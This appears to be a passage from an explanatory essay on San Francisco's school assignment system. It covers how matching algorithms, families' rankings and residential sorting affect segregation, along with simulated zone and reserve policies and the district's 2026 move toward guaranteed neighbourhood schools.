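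Families also have unequal information about schools. San Francisco had 72 elementary schools, and one parent told Robertson and colleagues that touring them was like a full-time job, so parents relied on each other. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020), white and well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools they saw as the best. These schools often had more white and well-off pupils.

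Some needs can't appear on a ranked list of schools. For *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues interviewed 27 parents and people who help families enrol, in two neighbouring districts. They describe a ranked list as a language with a very small vocabulary. San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create good programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for them. A parent who agreed couldn't say so on the form. Families also can't rank an integrated school system, because no single child's assignment can create one.

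Families' lists can also differ by race. *Overcoming Racial Gaps in School Preferences* (2024) found that Black and Hispanic families in New York City chose schools with fewer white and Asian pupils and lower average achievement than other families did, even when the children had the same test scores and lived in the same district. The schools they chose were also less effective at raising achievement. Families may have good reasons for such choices. San Francisco's advisory council, for example, had warned that Black pupils still faced racism in racially diverse classrooms. But whatever the reasons, if families' lists differ by race, a program that satisfies them will separate pupils by race.

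### Strategic lists and moving house

Even a family with clear preferences may not report them honestly. Under deferred acceptance it has no reason to lie, because a child rejected by one school competes for the next on the same terms as children who ranked that school first. Many parents don't know this. One told Robertson and colleagues of being advised to list as many schools as possible, and also to list only two to improve the chance of getting them. Listing only two is harmful under deferred acceptance. In San Francisco, a child who gets no listed school goes to the nearest school with a free place.

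San Francisco's parents had some reason to be suspicious. Until 2018 the district used a version of top trading cycles, a procedure that lets families exchange their priorities at different schools. Robertson and colleagues describe it as strategy-proof, meaning that no family can gain by misreporting its preferences. That is true of the standard procedure, but Allman and colleagues, who worked with the district, noted that the district's version was not strategy-proof. On their recommendation, the district changed to deferred acceptance in 2019.

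In 2017, families without priority for underserved neighbourhoods ranked 11.6 schools on average, compared with 5.5 for families with it. Robertson and colleagues suggest that strategic behaviour may be more common among privileged families. The figures are weak evidence of this, because a family nearly certain of its first choice has little reason to write a long list.

Families can also respond by moving house. *Zoned Out* (Artemov and Tomoeda, 2025) models this over the long term, with families who buy homes in school zones and whose school preferences may later change. Living in a zone gives a child priority at its school. In the model, neighbourhoods are least segregated by wealth when every child has to attend the local school, more segregated under deferred acceptance, and most segregated under top trading cycles. House prices in oversubscribed zones rise in the same order. The two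 choice procedures make schools more mixed than their neighbourhoods, but typically not by enough to offset the neighbourhoods' greater segregation.

A likely reason is that choice makes an address in a popular zone more valuable, because the address secures a place at the local school without obliging the child to take it. The result depends on schools giving priority to local children, so it may not hold where they favour poor neighbourhoods. Still, most comparisons of assignment rules keep every family at its current address, and the model shows how this can make choice look better for integration than it would be after families have had some years to move.

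### First choices in San Francisco

San Francisco's choice system took effect in the 2011–12 school year. Families could rank as many of the city's elementary schools as they liked. Oversubscribed programmes first took children with a sibling there, then children living in the fifth of census tracts with the lowest test scores, then those from the school's own attendance area. A separate lottery at each programme broke the remaining ties. The district's first stated goal was to reverse racial isolation and stop underserved pupils from being concentrated in the same schools.

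The priority for underserved neighbourhoods worked extremely well if success means getting a first choice. Robertson and colleagues analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. Of the pupils with this priority, 96 per cent got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of the others. But the average pupil with priority enrolled in a school where 45 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57 per cent for other pupils.

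Test scores partly reflect which children attend a school, so this gap overstates the difference in what the schools offered. Some families may also have preferred a nearby school or one with more children of the same background. But others may not have applied to a better-resourced school because they couldn't get there. The 96 per cent first-choice share doesn't show which explanation is right.

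Meanwhile, segregation increased, and by 2018 many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. In *As Parents Get More Choice, S.F. Schools Resegregate*, the San Francisco Public Press contrasted this with the fact that most families got their first choice. The newspaper reported that outside researchers and local education leaders mostly blamed school choice, but that income inequality, housing costs and the growth of language programmes also contributed.

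A better matching program could not have solved the problem. Robertson and Salehi point out that the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district would have fully met the objective but still failed at its main goal.

### Diversity, proximity and predictability

In December 2018 the Board of Education voted unanimously to begin a redesign, as SFUSD (2018) announced. The new system was to pursue three goals, and researchers at Stanford University helped the district to turn them into measures:

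- **Diversity** meant that each school should represent the district's social and racial mix. One measure was the share of African American, Latino and Pacific Islander pupils assigned to high-poverty schools, where the proportion of pupils entitled to free or cheaper lunches was more than 15 per cent above the district's.
- **Proximity** meant that every pupil should have the opportunity to attend a school close to home. The team measured the average distance, and the shares of pupils who lived within half a mile of their school or at least three miles from it.
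- **Predictability** meant that families should face less uncertainty. The measure was the share of programmes at which a pupil's admission would come down to a lottery.

The district wanted to divide the city into zones and let families choose only within their own. The researchers wrote a program that joined the 58 existing attendance areas into zones. It aimed to minimise the worst shortage of places in any zone, which is the longest-journey rule applied to places. Constraints limited the average distance to each zone's centre and how far its social mix could differ from the district's. Zones of four to six schools mostly reproduced the segregation of their neighbourhoods. In zones of nine to eleven schools, journeys were longer and families' choices tended to separate the pupils again. The researchers chose nine zones with six to eight schools each.

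They then simulated the assignment of 4,772 kindergarten applicants from 2018–19 under three policies. The first had zones only. The second added reserves, so that each school kept places for pupils from three groups of neighbourhoods in proportion to their numbers in the zone. The third kept city-wide choice and gave stronger priority to disadvantaged neighbourhoods. These are the results in the 2022 draft by Allman and colleagues, beside the assignment that the district actually made:

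| | Actual, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones and reserves | City-wide priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance (miles) | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Within half a mile | 34% | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| Three miles or more | 14% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Minority pupils in high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Programmes that depend on a lottery | – | 5% | 9% | 40% |
| First choice | 61% | 37% | 34% | 60% |
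| One of top three choices | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |
| Three miles or more, and ranked fifth or lower | 4% | 5% | 6% | 10% |

The city-wide priorities gave almost as many children their first choice as the old system did, and sent far fewer minority pupils to high-poverty schools. But they more than doubled the share of children who would travel at least three miles to a school their family had ranked fifth or lower, an increase that a count of first choices does not show.

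Zones with reserves did well on all three of the district's goals but gave families less choice. The draft uses families' rankings of all the city's schools, so a child whose favourite school lay outside the zone counts as having missed a first choice. This is the right way to count, because otherwise a district could raise the share of children who get their first choice by forbidding families to list popular schools.

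The simulated policies used predicted lists, so small differences from the actual assignment mean little. Families' preferences might also change under new rules. Board member Rachel Norton had made this objection to an earlier simulation of a change in priorities, according to San Francisco Public Press' *School board stalls on effort to address racial isolation*.

Lo, Mentzer and colleagues published the final study in the journal *PNAS* on 2 November 2026. Its abstract, which Roth reproduces, confirms that zones with reserves reduce segregation and keep students close to their schools, but reduce choice. It also reports that city-wide choice with reserves and priority by distance reduced segregation even further, but made the results less predictable. No policy was better than another on every measure.

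Oakland may have had an easier trade-off. Rothstein and colleagues simulated giving low-income pupils better access to sought-after schools in richer neighbourhoods, where local children had priority. Segregation fell dramatically without lowering the overall share of pupils offered their preferred schools. That share can stay the same because each place one child loses goes to another, so it doesn't show which families lost places.

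### The return to neighbourhood schools

San Francisco's Board of Education approved a zone-based policy in December 2020. Parents would be allowed to apply only within their own zone, with a possible exception for special education, according to KALW's *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy* (2020). In SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students*, Norton said the change would make enrolment simpler and more predictable and better support diverse schools.

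The zones never came into use. A research poster by Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2021), in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, gave 2023–24 as the first year. The draft a year later gave 2024–25, and Han's paper on a similar change in Seattle gave 2026–27.

On 13 October 2026 the Board voted five to two for a new system that would guarantee every child a place at a neighbourhood elementary school and still let families apply to some special programmes, such as language immersion. Boehm (2026), in *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*, reports that Alida Fisher and Supriya Ray voted against it. This vote set a direction for the policy. According to the district's statement, reproduced by Roth, the Board will take its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system will begin with children who enrol for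 2028–29.

The superintendent, Maria Su, argued that families shouldn't have to "roll the dice" or leave their neighbourhood to secure a child's future. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) reports that the decision went against broad support among parents for keeping the option to apply to any school. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that an alternative preserving more choice had been more popular with parents. A family can dislike the lottery without wanting less choice. Later that month, Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found that many parents who were unhappy with the old system also doubted that the new one would work.

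The guarantee should do well on predictability and probably on proximity, but diversity is an obvious worry. Early in the redesign, Allman and colleagues simulated automatic assignment to a neighbourhood school, with the option of applying elsewhere. They dropped the idea because it hardly changed the results and didn't improve diversity. The 2026 plan allows fewer applications elsewhere, so its effects could differ. If Artemov and Tomoeda's model is right, neighbourhoods might also become less segregated over time, but too late to help children who start school in 2028.

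The district also plans to invest in schools in every neighbourhood, beginning with the most underserved. If it succeeds, children will gain in ways that neither the length of their journeys nor the rank of their assigned schools measures. The politics may also change before the final vote. Boehm (2026) reported in *Tim Tung, Autumn Brown Garibay win final two S.F. school board seats* that candidates backed by GrowSF, a local political group, swept the school board election in November. District staff still have to draw the attendance areas, which will determine how far children travel and who their classmates are.
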